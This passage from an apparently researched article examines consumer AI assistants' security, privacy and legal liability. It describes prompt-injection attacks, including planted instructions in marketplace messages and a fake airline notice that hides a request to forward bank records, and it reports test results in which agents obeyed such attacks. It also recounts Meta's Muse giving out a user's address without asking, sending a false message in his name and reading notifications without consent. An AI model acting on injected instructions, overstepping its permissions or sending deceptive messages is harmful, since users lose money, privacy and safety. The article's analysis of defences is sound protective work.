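*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test, a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in thirty. But an attacker can keep trying, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably safer.

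*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft experiment, simulated a market in which customers' agents bought from businesses' agents, and some businesses planted instructions in their messages. Customer agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the strongest injections, and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. The choice of model therefore makes a great difference, but Instinct's users don't know which model is handling their money. Instinct also gives simple jobs to cheaper models, and these may include reading emails that contain planted instructions.

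All these tests date from 2025, and current models are probably harder to fool. But nobody seems to have published a comparable test of Instinct, Poke, Folk or Caddy.

### Muse sells a keyboard

An agent can do damage without an attacker. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a deal with a buyer and gave out Robb's home address without telling him, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). The buyer turned up late at night, and Muse then sent the buyer a false automated message from Robb's account: "Yep, I'm here!"

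Robb had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to Marketplace, where his pickup address was stored. He assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or telling a stranger where he lived. Arguably Muse did what its permissions allowed, but a human assistant would have known to ask. Robb had particular actions in mind, such as answering questions about the keyboard, but the permission covered the whole app.

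On another item, Muse seems to have suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which the permission doesn't explain. Meta acknowledged that error but did not comment further. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps and has been testing Grok Bot, though he would consider using Muse again.

Some mistakes are much harder to notice. In Microsoft's simulated market, agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. A traveller whose agent does this gets a good hotel room and never learns that there was a cheaper one nearby.

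No one has published an error rate for the four assistants, but even a low rate would lead to regular mistakes. An assistant that handles ten errands a day and gets 99 percent of them right makes a mistake every ten days on average. Most would be trivial, like a reminder at the wrong hour. Users could catch many of the expensive ones if the assistant asked for approval before every payment, but Instinct doesn't always ask.

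### What may Instinct do with the data?

In August 2026, as word of Instinct spread beyond its founder's circle, early users and the press raised concerns about how much of users' information it could access and about terms that let it train AI models on their data. Bhatia, who used Instinct for a month, had never been so excited and so uncomfortable about an AI product at the same time.

The company revised its privacy policy on 26 August, the same day it told the *Wall Street Journal* about its $250 million round. It may have been responding to the complaints or tidying the policy before the publicity. Instinct's revised *Privacy Policy* (2026) still allows the company to use "certain information" from the assistant's work to train its models unless the user opts out on a settings page. That work can involve private messages, passwords, card details and medical appointments, and the passage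 on training doesn't specify which of these are excluded. Instinct would have little reason to train a model on card numbers and good reason to remove them, but users have to trust that it does.

The opt-out is also limited:

- It applies only to the future, so Instinct can keep using models it has already trained on the person's data.
- It covers model training but not other ways of improving the service.
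- Instinct can still train on material flagged for safety review.
- Opting out may make the assistant less suited to the user's needs.

Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?* criticizes Instinct for training on users' information by default and says people can't remove or correct that information once it is in a training set. This criticism is largely right, and the first limit in Instinct's policy more or less confirms it. But Norton, which sells security software, overstates the risk when it warns that any personal, work or family information a user shares may end up in training. Instinct excludes from training everything it receives through its official connection to Google, including Gmail, Calendar and Drive, which for many users is most of what the assistant reads. The company also says it doesn't sell users' information.

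But the exclusion depends on how the data reaches Instinct. If a user connects Gmail, Instinct can't train on an email from the user's doctor. If the user forwards the same email to the assistant's own address, or asks about it in a text, the exclusion doesn't clearly apply. The exclusion also doesn't mention Outlook, or what the assistant sees when it watches the screen. Instinct can also train on the keystrokes, clicks and cursor positions it records as people use its services.

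Google's rules require this exclusion. They forbid outside companies from using Gmail data to train general AI models, and they require companies that keep the data on their own servers to pass regular security assessments. These rules protect people who connect Gmail to Poke, Folk or Caddy through Google's official interface, whatever those companies' own policies allow. Folk at first had each user create their own Google credentials, probably so that it could operate before it had Google's approval.

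Deleting data is harder than sharing it. Instinct's users can cut off its access to their Google account by telling the agent or changing a setting, but if they want to delete the Google data it has already collected, Instinct directs them to delete their whole Instinct account. Users can stop one of OpenAI's dots from sharing memories with ChatGPT, but they have to make a separate request to delete what ChatGPT has already received. Meta lets Muse's users delete their message history and some other information.

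California gives residents the right to have companies delete their data, but its privacy law mainly covers businesses with more than about $27 million in annual revenue and those that trade in personal information. Instinct has no revenue yet, so it may fall outside the law.

Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that there is "no taking back" what an agent has seen, and that an agent with access to a credit card takes in years of transactions within seconds. The agent can see those transactions if the user links the card account, but a card number alone only lets it pay. Typing in a card number is therefore less risky for privacy than connecting a bank account.

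### Leaks and disputed permissions

A company can also expose data it never meant to use. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have revealed the names, billing addresses and last four card digits of 1.2 percent of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. An assistant's servers would be a much better target for a thief than ChatGPT's were then. Instinct's cloud computers keep users' logins between jobs, so someone who broke into one could use the accounts directly.

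Sometimes the company and the user disagree about whether the user gave permission. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported in September that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including ones from Messages, without his permission. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the feature was "entirely opt-in" and required both a Mac security setting and a Messages connector. Aten said he had granted neither. Outsiders can't tell who is right. On 2 October, Apple announced new Mac controls because agents were gaining access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding.

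Muse and Dots come from companies with large security teams. Small teams like those at Instinct, Caddy and Nozomio are less likely to have someone watching for intruders around the clock, though they can write careful software and rent secure computers from a large cloud provider.

### Instinct's two checks

Shinn puts two separate checks around the model to guard against prompt injection and the model's own mistakes. One is the gatekeeper, which can block an action or ask the user to confirm it. The other, according to 虎嗅网, is a firewall that examines incoming content such as emails and web pages.

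With the fake airline notice, the firewall might detect the hidden request and remove it before the model reads it. If the firewall misses it, the model may prepare to forward the bank's messages. The gatekeeper could still block this, since sending bank records to an unknown address has nothing to do with watching a flight. Using both checks is sensible because an attack has to get past each of them. The gatekeeper also helps with ordinary mistakes, which the firewall can't catch because there is no hostile input to remove.

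The design is weaker against attacks that resemble the user's request. If the traveller wants a hotel and an injected instruction sends the agent to a fake booking site, the gatekeeper receives a request for a hotel payment of about the right amount. Asking the user to confirm might not help, because a text with a plausible hotel name and price gives the traveller no reason to refuse. People who get many confirmation requests may also start approving them without reading.

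Filters of this kind have done badly in independent tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, including several filters that scan incoming text. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the developers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. Instinct's checks might do better, especially since the researchers mostly attacked one defence at a time. But the paper shows that a developer's own description proves little, and Instinct hasn't published even a success rate for its checks.

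Poke takes a simpler approach: it requires the user's approval for any action prompted by an email or a scheduled trigger, so it can stop an attack without recognising it. Waiting for approval is slower, and would prevent some of what makes Instinct attractive, such as rebooking a cancelled flight while the user is asleep. Folk hands control back to the user when a website asks for a login or a payment, which protects the user's money but not necessarily their inbox.

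Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, won't give any commercial agent access to his email, bank details or health records. He told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help, but that leading technology companies had rushed these products out without enough security. Kovetz runs Silverfort, which sells protection against misuse of logins, so he has a commercial interest in caution. His advice to share little is sound, but it is more useful to people using Muse or Caddy, which can do some things with access to only a calendar, than to people who want an agent to book a trip.

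### Who pays for the wrong flight?

If an assistant buys the wrong thing, the user usually bears the loss, at least in the United States. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a binding contract for the person using it even if nobody reviewed the terms. If Instinct's agent buys a plane ticket, the traveller is therefore bound by the purchase.

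If an agent books a flight for the wrong Friday, the bank probably won't refund the ticket. Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but the traveller gave the agent the card to buy the ticket. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for something that never arrived or wasn't as described, but the airline supplied the ticket it described.

Airlines must normally give a full refund to customers who book directly and cancel within 24 hours of booking, but only if they book at least a week before departure. The rule wouldn't help someone who texted, "I need to be in New York tonight."

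If an attacker's injected instructions trick the agent into buying something, the courts have yet to settle how the $50 limit on liability for unauthorised credit card charges applies. The user authorised the agent to buy things, but not at the attacker's direction. Debit cards offer less protection. A customer who waits more than two business days to report a theft can lose up to $500, and possibly more after 60 days. The law also generally doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card to the person who made it.

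A user could still argue that Instinct, the assistant's maker, was careless, but American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Technology companies also commonly limit their liability to what the customer has paid, which could be nothing for a free service. Instinct warns people not to rely on the assistant for anything requiring financial judgment, even though it spends their money. Meta has done more to protect users, since Stripe's Link covers some of Muse's purchases.

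New EU rules that make software companies liable for defective products are due to apply from 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not the price of the wrong ticket if an agent buys one. They might help someone whose agent deleted their family photos.

Instinct could solve the problem commercially by refunding its own mistakes. If one purchase in 200 went wrong and Instinct repaid the full amount, refunds on $1 billion of purchases a year would cost $5 million, a quarter of what it would earn from a 2 percent commission. That is expensive but affordable, and a guarantee would be much better evidence of reliability than a description of the gatekeeper.

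### Friends who never signed up

An AI agent that reads someone's inbox also reads what their friends and family wrote, so a person who avoids agents can still end up in an agent's memory. In August 2026 OpenAI let ChatGPT search Apple Messages on a Mac. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) points out that one person can open years of conversations to ChatGPT this way without permission from anyone else in them. Veronica Rivera, who teaches at Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, made the same point about agents to Grantham-Philips.

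A user's friends have fewer protections than the user. If someone lets Instinct read their text messages, what a friend wrote about a divorce or an illness may become training data. The opt-out is on the user's settings page, but the friend has no account and probably doesn't know that the assistant has read their messages.

American law mostly permits users to share a friend's messages with an assistant. Federal wiretap law requires the consent of only one party to a conversation, and people have long been free to show their friends' letters to others. European data protection rules exempt people who handle information for purely personal purposes, but not the companies that provide the tools they use. An assistant's maker therefore needs a legal basis for processing the friend's messages, and the friend can ask what data the company holds about them, though few people would know to do so.

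An agent's mistakes can also affect strangers. Muse told the man who came to collect Robb's keyboard that someone was home, and the man was left standing outside a stranger's house at night. Robb said it could have been much worse if the seller had been more vulnerable.

### When the caller is software

The people who answer Instinct's calls haven't agreed to talk to an AI. The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law against robocalls. Callers generally need a person's consent before using such a voice to call their mobile phone, and violations can cost $500 a call, or $1,500 if deliberate.

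The consent requirement mostly doesn't apply to business landlines, so an agent can phone a restaurant's front desk. It matters when a plumber or hairdresser takes bookings on a mobile. An assistant's maker could argue that anyone who advertises a number has agreed to calls about bookings, and the commission has long taken a similar view of people who give out their numbers. But the maker can't be sure of winning, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that lower courts needn't follow the commission's reading of this law.

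At the beginning of the call, the caller must also identify who is responsible for it. The existing rule doesn't specifically require the caller to disclose that it is an AI, although the commission proposed requiring this in 2024. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure that people in the EU know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

Recording calls is riskier for the companies. An agent that talks on the phone has to turn the other person's words into text, and its maker will often want to keep the transcript. California requires consent from everyone on a confidential call before it is recorded. In February 2025 a federal judge there let a lawsuit proceed against Google, whose software transcribed and analysed customers' calls to other companies. The judge reasoned that Google might count as an eavesdropper because it was able to use the calls for its own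 purposes, such as improving its models. The decision was an early one and concerned call centres, but a company that trains on its agent's work by default would find it hard to argue that it can't use calls this way.
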